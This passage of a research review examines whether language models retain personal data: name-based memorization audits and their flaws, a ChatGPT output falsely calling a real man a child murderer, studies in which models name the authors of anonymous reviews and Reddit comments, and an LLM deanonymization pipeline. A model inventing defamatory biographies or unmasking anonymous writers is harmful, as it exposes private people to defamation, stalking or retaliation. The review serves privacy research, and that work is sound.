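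Larger models didn't consistently do better. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 scored 18.7% for the lesser-known group, below the smaller version. But even the people in this group had Wikidata entries, and Staufer measured their web presence partly by their Wikipedia page views, so they were more public than Aino, let alone Celeste.

### Adapting the test to commercial models

WikiMem needs the model's probability for a sentence the tester wrote, which most chat services don't provide. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, therefore turned the test into a completion task. Their tool, LMP2, lets people check 50 of the properties for their own name. The user enters the true answer, and the tool has the model complete a sentence that stops after the first two letters of that answer, such as "Aino lives in He".

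LMP2 also sends 20 random two-letter beginnings as decoys. It words each sentence five ways, so a fact with one true answer takes 105 prompts. The tool then ranks the answers, mainly by how often the model gave each one.

Staufer and Morehouse first audited eight models on 100 famous people. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Grok-3 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 scored 0.47, compared with 0.19 for Qwen3 4B and 0.16 for Ministral 8B. The larger models were much better at family facts. Grok-3 had a precision of 0.71 for mothers' names, while Ministral 8B had 0.02.

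The audit also measured confidence, or how strongly a model's answers converged on one value. Confident answers could still be wrong. For net worth, GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.85, but its precision was 0.01. Several models kept answering "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for phone numbers.

The audit's figures for dates of birth are hard to interpret. All eight models had a precision of at least 0.73, even the one with 4 billion weights, yet the paper lists their recall as zero. The scoring software also accepted answers that were only similar in meaning to the correct answer, so it may have counted some wrong dates as correct.

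### What GPT-4o got right about 303 people

Staufer and Morehouse then recruited 303 residents of 19 EU countries to test GPT-4o on facts about themselves. Each participant chose three properties and judged the model's answers. Participants marked 45% of the top guesses as correct. The table shows some of the properties they tested.

| Property | People who chose it | Correct | Already online, according to participants |
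|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 83.6% | 44.3% |
| Native language | 56 | 76.8% | 66.1% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38.5% | 33.3% |
| Residence | 24 | 29.2% | 58.3% |
| Occupation | 30 | 6.7% | 83.3% |
| Handedness | 17 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4.4% | 48.9% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19.1% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some properties, including 74.3% for eye colour.)

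The paper's main result is that GPT-4o was at least 60% accurate on 11 of the 50 properties. These include awards received, which only three people tested, and the number of people the participant had killed, which GPT-4o got right for seven out of eight participants, presumably by answering zero.

Accuracy was 60.8% for facts that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. The gap could be a sign of memorization, but the two groups contain different kinds of facts. Sex, for example, is usually apparent online and can often be guessed from a name, whereas no participant reported that their handedness was online.

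Facts about work and education make a better test because they are harder to guess from a name. Participants said that 79 of 107 such facts were online, but GPT-4o got only 19 right. The LMP2 tool may have caused some of the misses because it often cuts answers to a single word, which makes it harder to give a university's name or a two-word job title. Still, a model that had memorized these facts should have done better.

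Rare names didn't improve accuracy either, which was 45.6% for participants who considered their name rare and 50.0% for those who considered it common. If GPT-4o had been recalling individuals, a rare name should have helped, because fewer people share it. Accuracy did vary with whether participants thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, at 50.3% for those who thought it did and 28.4% for those who didn't. All of this suggests that GPT-4o was making inferences from the names.

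Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation, and only 5% when GPT-4o was right. But 72% of participants wanted developers to erase or correct personal data that models generate about them.

These findings are compatible because participants mostly tested harmless facts, not the kind that worry people most. In a separate survey of 155 people, the greatest concerns were about phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions. In the GPT-4o study, only four people tested their phone number and nine tested a medical condition, and GPT-4o got none of them right.

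### The first two letters of the answer

Staufer and Morehouse considered whether GPT-4o was just naming the most common trait. If it had answered "brown" for everyone's eye colour, it would have been wrong about everyone with blue eyes, but its accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits too. They found this hard to explain by naive guessing, though they couldn't rule out cues in the names.

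The published method suggests another explanation. Suppose Bram, who has never appeared online, has blue eyes and tries LMP2. LMP2 sends GPT-4o the text "Bram's eye color is bl" and four other wordings that end in the same letters. GPT-4o can complete "bl" as "blue" without any information about Bram.

The decoys should prevent this by prompting the model with the beginnings of other colours, but LMP2 builds them only from a consonant and a vowel, in either order, or from two vowels. Blue, brown, green and grey all begin with two consonants, so no decoy can match them, and a "bl" in a prompt must have come from the user's answer. A decoy could match hazel, but LMP2 picks only 20 of the 235 possible letter pairs, so "ha" appears about 9% of the time.

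LMP2 does have a correction for what the model would answer about anyone. It runs the same prompts with "Person" in place of the name and subtracts the resulting probabilities. For Bram, this should work well, because "Person" followed by "bl" also leads to "blue" and the corrected probability would be close to zero. However, the correction has little influence on the ranking:

score(v) = 0.95 × (number of times the model gave v ÷ number of times it gave its most frequent answer) + 0.05 × corrected probability of v

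If "blue" is the most frequent answer, with five appearances, it scores about 0.95 even though Bram's name contributed nothing. An answer that appeared four times and had a corrected probability of 1 would score only 0.81. The correction affects the confidence score more, and LMP2 hides results with very low confidence, so it may hide some of these answers.

An experiment in the paper's appendix also suggests that the decoys do little. Staufer and Morehouse ran LMP2 on famous people with Llama 3.1 8B and varied the number of decoys. The true answer came first in 52.98% of tests with no decoys, 53.50% with 20 and 53.82% with 50. With no decoys, every prompt contains the beginning of a true answer, so adding decoys should have lowered the rate if they had produced serious competitors. Staufer and Morehouse instead took the stable rate as a sign that 20 decoys were enough.

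In the same experiment, the person's true sex or gender ranked first in 5.6% of tests with the original WikiMem method and 53.9% with LMP2. Staufer had suspected that safety training caused the low rate. The correction for similar names may also have contributed by subtracting what a name reveals about someone's sex.

The first two letters of an answer don't always reveal it. GPT-4o got handedness right for only one of 17 people, although "ri" should have been an easy hint for anyone right-handed. For someone who weighs 74 kilograms, the first two digits are the whole answer, but most of the random pairs of digits used as decoys were also plausible weights. GPT-4o got 24% of weights right.

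The hints may also have affected the comparison between famous and invented people. Staufer and Morehouse ran the audit on 100 invented names, and the models were less confident about these than about the famous ones. They took this as evidence that LMP2 can distinguish memory or inference from guesswork. But invented people have no true answers, so their prompts presumably contained only decoys. They also paired first names with surnames from different countries, which made the names unlikely to belong to anyone but gave the models weaker clues about nationality and language.

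A better control would send each participant's two-letter hints with somebody else's name, matched for sex and nationality. If GPT-4o still got about 45% right, the participants' own names would have contributed almost nothing beyond cues to sex and nationality. If it did worse, the correction for guesses described earlier could estimate how much it had retained. Without such a control, the 45% measures how well GPT-4o can complete a fact from a name and a hint, but is weak evidence that the model knows anything about these 303 people.

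Outputs alone can't show where an association came from. In their later paper on the same study, Staufer and colleagues therefore recommend comparing outputs with several baselines and recording the exact prompts, model version and date so that others can check the result.

The findings may not hold for current models. GPT-4o is old, and even GPT-5, the newest in the eight-model audit, is no longer OpenAI's latest. Newer models may retain more about someone like Aino. They may also be better at completing a word from two letters, so a higher score on LMP2 wouldn't necessarily mean they retain more.

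### Namesakes and outdated facts

LMP2 identifies people only by name, so GPT-4o may answer with facts it learned about someone else with the same name. A private individual who shares a name with a celebrity, for example, may get the celebrity's biography. A participant will mark true facts about a namesake as errors unless they also happen to apply to the participant.

A tester can add context to a name, such as "Jane Doe from Stuttgart", but this also gives the model something to guess from. If the prompt describes Aino as a linguist in Helsinki, a model will probably answer that she speaks Finnish, whatever her name. Staufer and colleagues warn that context can also push a model towards stereotypes.

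Adding context can also lower the measured rate. When Staufer added up to four true facts to the WikiMem sentences, the rates fell for every model. Staufer attributes this to the model spreading its probability over more plausible continuations. An audit should therefore add only enough context to distinguish the namesakes, and use the same context with its control names.

Audits also differ in how they score outdated facts. WikiMem accepts any value that Wikidata lists, without checking whether it is still true. The eight-model audit was stricter in at least one case. It marked Grok-3 wrong for naming a film star's earlier studio instead of the one in the answer key. A former employer could count as a success in one audit and an error in another.

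Whether outdated facts should count depends on the harm. An old address may send a stalker to the wrong house, but an old conviction can still lead a landlord to turn someone down. Reporting current and former facts separately would be more informative.

### False biographies

A model can also attach an invented life story to a real name. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT about himself, it answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children and trying to murder the third. The crimes and conviction were made up, but according to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*, the answer correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town.

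The true details make the story more dangerous, because they identify him and make the rest easier to believe. They are weaker evidence that the model had retained information about him, since it could have produced the number and gender of his children by chance, though the town would be harder to get right that way. Many people ask chatbots about themselves, and an invented biography that happens to match someone's life is more likely to reach the press than one that gets everything wrong. To test whether the model had retained information about him, a researcher would have needed to ask the same question many times, both about him and about similar names.

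In another case, the cause seems clearer. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a long-time court reporter whom ChatGPT presented as a criminal, mixing him up with the cases he had covered. His name probably appeared near descriptions of crimes in many articles. More text about a person can therefore create false associations as well as true ones, if the model links a name to a crime without learning how they are related.

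On 20 March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority. noyb (2025) accuses OpenAI of violating the GDPR's requirement to keep personal data accurate. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop producing false results. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb argues, in remarks republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that a "tiny disclaimer" isn't enough.

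The complaint was still pending in November 2026, according to noyb's case page. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has become the lead authority, and the last entry in the case log is from June 2025.

ChatGPT no longer produces the story about Holmen. According to heise online, noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's ability to search the web. The model's weights may not have changed, so only a test with web search off could show whether the model would still produce the story. In an earlier complaint, from 2024, noyb asked OpenAI to correct someone's date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but couldn't correct the data.

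### Whether an invented fact is personal data

The accuracy principle applies only to personal data, so OpenAI's liability may depend on whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that standard, a fairy tale in which Holmen kills a dragon would presumably not be personal data, but an answer to "Who is Holmen?" would be.

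A good argument for counting false statements as personal data is that otherwise there would be nothing to correct under the accuracy principle.

Staufer and Morehouse propose a different test, which would treat statements that a model makes consistently about someone as personal data, whether or not they are true. If the answers varied from one query to the next, the person would have no right to have them corrected or erased. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would not count as personal data, which seems reasonable. But an accusation of murder can do serious damage even if a model makes it only once. The best argument for the test is that it is hard to correct an answer the model may never give again.

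This dispute is separate from the one over whether a model's weights contain personal data, which the EDPB opinion addresses. Even the Hamburg authority, which denies that they do, accepts that people can demand corrections to a chatbot's output. A complaint about accuracy can therefore rely on a record of what the chatbot wrote, without showing how the model produced it. But a request to remove someone from the weights needs evidence that the model retained something about them, and name-based audits have so far produced little such evidence for private individuals.

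## Naming the author of an unsigned text

In authorship attribution, the reverse of the name-based audit, a researcher gives a model an unsigned text and asks who wrote it. If the text is new, the model can't have memorized it together with its author's name. If the prompt also contains no list of candidates and no samples of their writing, the model has only the text and what it learned in training. To correctly name Aino as the author, it must have retained something that links her name to her field, her opinions or the way she writes.

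Lucky guesses are much less of a problem here than in tests of eye colour or native language, because there are thousands or millions of possible answers. Researchers still need to check whether the text contains the author's own name, as it may when the author cites their earlier work. They also need to check whether the model keeps naming the same few well-known writers, because it will then be right whenever one of them is the author.

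### From truesight to Piper's test

People who experiment with language models call this ability truesight. The term covers working out anything about an author from their text, including their native language, job or name. *Truesight*, a post that proposes a benchmark for the ability, explains why training would produce it. Knowing who wrote a text is one of the best clues to its next token, so a model that recognizes a blogger from the first paragraph can better predict the second. Developers therefore don't have to train this ability on purpose.

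Many early reports were about base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. In 2024, for example, a prolific blogger found that the base version of GPT-4 would fill in the right name when given a new comment followed by "Author:". The *Truesight* post calls most of this evidence anecdotal and lists more ordinary explanations that a proper test should rule out, including topic, named places and companies, formatting, and memorized text.

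The journalist Kelsey Piper privately tested new models by pasting in her own unpublished writing and asking who wrote it. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reports that she announced on 17 April 2026 that a model had finally passed. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her after reading 125 words of a draft column about a television series, while ChatGPT and Gemini named other well-known commentators. Opus 4.7 also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier.

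Piper had switched off the chatbot's memory, and she got the same result through Anthropic's programming interface (API) and from a friend's computer, so the model was probably not reading her account details. Such details can affect the answer. One reader who tried to replicate the test at first got names from a list of favourite writers in their own settings, but repeatedly got Piper after deleting the list.

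Another reader suggested that the model had learned that Piper plays this guessing game and named her whenever someone else played it. This could explain why it named her as a possible author of a friend's messages. It doesn't explain why the model named other members of the same circle when given other passages by her friends. Piper thinks friends pick up one another's writing habits. None of the friends she tested had published much under their own names, and the model identified none of them. People like them may be hard to identify, but a better-known friend could be blamed for what they write.

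Others soon tried the test on themselves. The day after Piper's announcement, Stevens's *Claude knows who you are* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 reliably identified a self-described very minor internet personality. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that identifying the columnist Megan McArdle took 1,132 words from an unpublished novel, but fewer from a eulogy. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that a Semafor journalist used part of his 2019 book. That is a weaker test, because the model may have memorized the book.

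In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi counted how often the model named the right author over repeated attempts. Given a prompt with two short messages, one of which mentioned a list of Finns, the model named Järviniemi in 12 of 30 attempts and another Finnish writer in 17. In another test, Järviniemi shortened a 500-word essay until the model stopped recognizing its author. Removing one sentence, distinctive more for its phrasing than its content, cut the success rate from six in 12 to none in 12. Järviniemi takes this as a sign that the model uses style, but one sentence is weak evidence, especially since it was singled out because accuracy dropped without it.

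Järviniemi also found that the model is biased towards writers from the rationalist community, an online circle interested in reasoning and AI. When given a single bland sentence about a talk with the writer's mother, the model most often guessed a famous blogger from that community. Members of the community may therefore be more likely to be named, rightly or wrongly.

The next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never named a writer whom Opus 4.7 had identified, according to the follow-up post *Claude Doesn't Know Who You Are*. Commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic had suppressed the ability to identify writers, lost it through some other change in training, or released a weaker model overall. One commenter said that Opus 4.8 still recognized 500 words of their writing. Such reports show that identification is possible, but not how often it works, because people choose which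 texts to try and which results to post.

### A test on 18,677 texts

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, measured how often models can name the author of an unsigned text. They gave models one text at a time, with no web access, tools, candidate authors or writing samples. They asked each model to list clues, assess the evidence, name the author and give a confidence between 0 and 1. They removed bylines, biographies and similar giveaways from the texts. They also used APIs to keep account details out of the prompts, after a model in an early run through a coding tool quoted the account holder's email address.

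Most of the texts were peer reviews for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), written by 3,342 people. Neither the reviews nor their authors' identities were ever public. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the paper who had co-chaired the conference programme, ran this part of the study himself with ethics approval and did not share the reviews with his co-authors.

The table shows the percentage of texts whose author each model named correctly.

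| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Recent published reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Recent papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
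| Recent stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Recent Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The model had to give the exact username for Reddit but could name any co-author for a paper, which makes the paper task easier. The ICML scores allow for abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2's score falls to 50.2%, compared with about 0.03% for naming ICML reviewers at random.

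The low scores on published reviews are partly due to AI-written reviews. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 770 of the reviews as AI-generated, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of these, compared with 39.3% of the rest. Fable 5.2 scored 78% on the 90 reviews from the Nature family of journals.

A disgruntled ICML author would also have a list of possible reviewers, because the conference publishes its reviewers' names. When the researchers added the 3,672 listed names to the prompt for a sample of 2,000 reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84.1%. The model therefore identified the reviewer in about nine in ten of the reviews written by someone on the list.

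### Whether the models had seen the texts

Since the ICML reviews were never public, a model can't have learned who wrote them by training on online copies. For the other large collections, Desai and colleagues used texts published after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 can't have trained on any of these texts, yet it named the account behind 17% of the Reddit comments.

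The safeguard is slightly weaker for Fable 5.2, which came out in November, after the researchers had finished collecting the public texts. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but such dates generally apply to pretraining, and later training stages can include newer text. This doesn't affect the ICML result, although the models may have seen the public list of ICML reviewers in training. The list doesn't show who wrote which review, but it could help the models narrow down the candidates even when the prompt contains no names.

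The ICML reviews are also better evidence of a retained profile than the Reddit comments. Reviews are mostly anonymous, so a model has to identify reviewers using what it learned from other kinds of text, such as their papers. A Reddit commenter may have posted hundreds of similar comments under the same username. The Reddit result therefore doesn't show whether a model would recognize Quillfern as the author of a letter to a landlord.

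### Style, topic and self-citation

When a reviewer asks why a particular paper wasn't cited, the reviewer is often its author. Of the 1,559 published reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these, compared with 17% of the others. In 82 of the 106, the citation included the reviewer's name, so the model could have taken it from the prompt. The researchers also left self-citations in the private ICML reviews. If self-citations are as rare there as in the published reviews, about 7%, they can account for only a small part of the 55%.

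Topic is a stronger clue for papers than for reviews. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 varying amounts of information about 34 recent papers that Pangram had labelled human-written and asked for two names, one junior and one senior. At least one was a co-author for 12% of papers when the model had only five keywords, 53% when it had the title and abstract, and 76% when it had the full text. The first two prompts asked who works on the topic rather than who wrote the paper, so the comparison isn't exact. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) also gave models only titles and abstracts, with five experts to choose from for each paper. They found that the models narrowed the choice to a few plausible authors, and attribute this to people's stable habits in choosing and framing problems.

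For reviews, knowing the topic hardly helps. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in 2.0% of cases when given the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, compared with 28.4% when it read the review. But a review contains its author's views and technical preferences as well as their style, so the comparison doesn't show which of these the model used.

The models' explanations can't settle the question either. Fable 5.2's explanations tended to mention prior work or technical reasoning when it was right and the general structure of the review when it was wrong. Desai and colleagues also checked 5,414 factual claims in other models' explanations and found support for 95.9% of them, but a true statement about an author may not be why the model named them. Piper got confident explanations that made no sense, including one that relied on effective altruists' supposed love of a 1940s comedy, and thinks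 models make up their explanations after choosing a name.

Whether a model names Aino because of her writing style or because of the problems she works on, it has retained information about her. The distinction between style and topic therefore matters less for measuring retention than for someone trying to hide, who can change their phrasing more easily than their opinions.

### How far an adversary could trust an answer

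Fable 5.2 was right only 31% of the time, but its stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, which would make it more useful to an employer hunting for a whistleblower. Across the published texts, it gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of these were correct, accounting for about 80% of all its correct answers. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given with a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's stated confidence was nearly useless, averaging 43% when only 5% of its answers were correct.

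Repeating the question helps less. Desai and colleagues ran the Reddit test five times with Fable 5.2. The model was right every time for 25.0% of comments, wrong every time for 63.2%, and right in some runs for 11.8%. It gave the same answer in all five runs for 404 comments but was wrong about 94 of them, so a consistent answer can still point to the wrong person.

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. The pattern is clearest for stories and published reviews, though part of the difference among stories may arise because better-known authors publish longer ones. Piper's 125 words were enough for an attribution because the model already had so much to match them with.

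### Who can be identified

The Reddit results depend heavily on how much someone posts. The table groups comments by how often their author posted in the same forum between June 2025 and May 2026.

| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
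| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

The same pattern holds for stories. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of the stories by writers with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and of all 34 stories by writers whose books had more than 10,000 ratings there.

Posting counts are only a rough measure of how much a model has learned about someone. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments in a C++ forum, but only 13% in an anthropology forum. One possible reason is that developers include more text about programming in training data.

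Desai and colleagues found that a model's rating of its familiarity with a person was a better predictor of whether it could identify them. In a separate prompt containing only a name or username, they asked each model twice to rate its familiarity from 0 to 3, then averaged the answers. For Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5's rating separated those it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for posting activity. Among accounts with similar activity, it identified 17–56% of those with an average rating of at least 1.5 and at most 14% of the rest.

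The ratings also predicted accuracy for ICML reviewers. Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated 0 and was right about 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. A reviewer's paper and citation counts correlated only weakly with success (0.13 and 0.11). The correlation was stronger (0.31) for the number of times the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, a public training corpus. One model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy, so they seem to reflect how visible people are in training data generally.

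Someone worried about exposure could therefore ask a model to rate their own name or username. But a low rating doesn't guarantee safety. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 35 of 840 Reddit comments from accounts it rated below 1.5. A high rating could also be due to a namesake.

More reasoning lets a model identify some people it barely knows. The researchers tested 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts at different reasoning settings. These are Fable 5.2's results, grouped by its own familiarity ratings:

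| Familiarity with the account | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 6.7% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 71.9% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Longer reasoning helps with rarely mentioned facts in much the same way. For the 19 slightly familiar accounts that had answers at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 44.2%, but that is a small sample. The researchers also ran part of this comparison through Anthropic's coding tool, where Fable 5.2 refuses far more often, so the comments it answered may not be typical.

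### Whether these people are private individuals

Most ICML reviewers and most heavy Reddit posters have no encyclopedia entry and have never been in the news, so they count as private individuals here. But they are much less private in another respect, because they have published a lot of text under one name. Aino and Quillfern resemble these prolific writers, while Bram and Celeste resemble the people whom the models almost never identified.

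Academics chose to publish their papers, but they have reason to expect anonymity as reviewers. A junior researcher who criticizes a senior colleague's paper may rely on it. For Quillfern, the answer would be a username rather than a legal name, but it would still link an unsigned text to ten years of posts, including those about a chronic illness. It might also let someone who already knows who wrote the text discover the account.

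The Reddit figures describe people who write more than most Reddit users, and in longer comments. The researchers chose 32 forums where people write at length and used only comments with at least 200 words. Active users also contributed more comments to the test. Fable 5.2's accuracy was 31% per comment but 24% when each user counted equally, and it identified 26% of users at least once.

These results are still much stronger evidence of retention than GPT-4o's answers about 303 Europeans in the LMP2 audit. GPT-4o is a much older model, and the people in the audit had probably published less than a typical ICML reviewer. An unsigned text also gives a model more information than a name does, so it may trigger an association that a direct question would not. A model that recognizes someone's writing may still be unable to state their date of birth.

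### Adding web search and a list of candidates

A determined adversary would also use information from outside the model. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They gave a model web search and a summary of everything each person had posted, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The model correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

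The researchers also tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interview transcripts that Anthropic had released. Unlike the Hacker News users, these scientists had expected some anonymity. The researchers judged that the model had correctly identified nine of them, but couldn't be certain that every match was right.

A second method searches a fixed pool of candidates, in four steps:

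1. A model summarizes what each person's posts reveal about them.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers and finds the candidates most similar to the target.
3. A model compares the best candidates in detail and picks one or none.
4. The adversary keeps only the matches in which the model has enough confidence.

The method searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. With a threshold that made 99% of its answers correct, it found 45.1% of the matches. An older technique, based on one that researchers had used to identify people from film ratings, found 0.1%. Having more candidates made the task only moderately harder. With 90% of its answers correct, the method found 68.3% of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000.

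In most of these tests, everyone the adversary was looking for was in the pool. In practice, the author of an anonymous text may not be, and then every name is wrong. Lermen and colleagues express the effect as

precision = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

Here π is the share of targets who are in the pool. For those targets, TPR is how often the method names the right person and FMR is how often it names someone else. FPIR is how often it names anyone when the target isn't in the pool. Suppose TPR is 50% and FMR and FPIR are both 2%. If every target is in the pool, 96% of the names the method gives are correct. That figure drops to 71% if one target in ten is in the pool, and to 20% if one in 100 is.

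Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 were in the pool, their method could identify 9% of those who were, with 90% of its answers correct. This seems too optimistic. The estimate probably reflects a threshold at which the method named nobody for any of the 5,000 users they tested who weren't in the pool. Zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the names would be correct.

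The 67% figure was also measured on people who had publicly linked their accounts, and who probably revealed more in their posts than someone trying to hide their identity would. The researchers acknowledge this bias.

These results can't be compared directly with the 31% for Reddit comments, because the model received a whole posting history instead of one comment and could look things up. They measure how well an adversary can connect public information, much of which the model may never have retained. Memory may still have contributed, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in most training data. Lermen and colleagues argue that memory can't be the whole explanation because more reasoning improved the results. This argument is weak, because Desai and colleagues found that more reasoning also helps when a model relies only on its weights. Better evidence that memory isn't the whole explanation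 is that the method matched people on what they said in the texts it received.

### Rewriting a text to hide its author

Desai and colleagues also tested whether rewriting protects an author. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text to make its style less recognizable while keeping its meaning, then asked Argon and Opus 5.5 to name the author again.

Rewriting protected the six volunteers' private reviews the most. Both models' accuracy on these fell from about 41% to about 15%. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on papers, probably because rewording leaves a paper's subject and references intact. Opus 5.5 also still identified most of the 34 story authors who were highly familiar to it, naming 32 from the original texts and an average of 27.5 from the rewrites.

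Rewriting a text might protect its author less against Fable 5.2, which wasn't part of this test and is better at recognizing authors. The ideas in a text also identify its author, so the safest rewrite might be too vague to be worth posting.

When the researchers used the API, models rarely refused to name an author. Even Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which refused most often, did so for fewer than 2% of texts. Fable 5.2 gave no answer far more often through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool (323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments), than through the API (14).

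How often a model names an author also depends on the wording of the request and where the model is used. In a follow-up with 500 Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named someone for 480 when given the full prompt through the API, and for 296 when asked only which user had written the comment. The same question in Claude Code produced a name for only 34. Most refusals cited the danger of naming the wrong person and few mentioned privacy, although a correct name can do just as much harm.

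## Writing in a particular person's style

A model that recognizes Quillfern's writing may also be able to write comments that pass for Quillfern's. A user can ask for an imitation by pasting in samples of someone's writing or by giving only a name or username.

A model can imitate even Bram when the prompt includes samples of Bram's writing, so a successful imitation doesn't show that the model has retained anything about Bram from training. Given only a name, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The two tasks overlap for prolific writers, because a model that recognizes the author of the samples can also use what it has retained about that author.

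### How to score an imitation

Persona fidelity is how closely a model's imitation of a person matches that person's own writing or answers. Researchers score the writing in several ways:

- In attribution, a classifier trained on real texts picks the author of the imitation from a list of candidates.
- In verification, software compares the imitation with real texts by the target and decides whether one person wrote them all.
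- An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the researcher measures how similar the lists are. A common choice is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), which its developers trained on millions of Reddit posts to give similar numbers to texts by the same author.
- Word statistics compare how often two writers use function words such as "the" and "of", which say little about the subject of a text.
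- Human or AI judges read the texts and say whether they sound like the same person.

One well-known word statistic is Burrows' Delta:

Delta(A, B) = average over common words of |z(A) − z(B)|

Here z is how far a writer's use of a word lies above or below the average, in standard deviations. A score of 0 means identical habits, but even two texts by the same writer score above 0. When Desai and colleagues used a version of Delta to compare AI models, two random halves of a single model's output were about 0.2 apart.

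A score therefore needs two reference points. The ceiling is how similar the target's own texts are to each other, and the floor is how similar texts by different people are. An imitation's position between them is

position = (similarity of imitation to target − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

A position of 1 means the imitation is as close to the target's writing as the target's other texts are, and a position of 0 means it is no closer than a stranger's writing.

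Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Sawant had Qwen 3 32B, an open model, imitate 50 bloggers. By LUAR, the imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508, well below the floor of 0.626 and the ceiling of 0.756. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), a shorter workshop paper on the same experiment, also gives reference points for function words, with a floor of 0.695 and a ceiling of 0.742. By that measure, the imitations scored 0.741 to 0.761, and texts from a control prompt that contained nothing about the blogger's style also scored around the ceiling. The model had apparently just used function words at average rates.

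AI judges had a different problem, a bias toward the features that AI models pick out. Sawant asked one to list five stylistic traits for each blogger and check the texts for them. Imitations written from an AI-generated style profile showed 54% of the traits, compared with 43% for the bloggers' own posts, because the profile contained the same features the judge favored. When Sawant repeated the listing for ten bloggers, the judge produced largely different traits each time.

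An imitation of someone's writing can deceive people who know that person and still fail an expert comparison. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes a man who murdered his wife and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists saw that he used them in different grammatical positions.

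No single measure of style imitation is reliable, so it is best to use several. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (De Wynter and Jauhar, 2025) tested common measures on eight writing tasks and found that combinations consistently did better than any one alone.

### Imitation from samples

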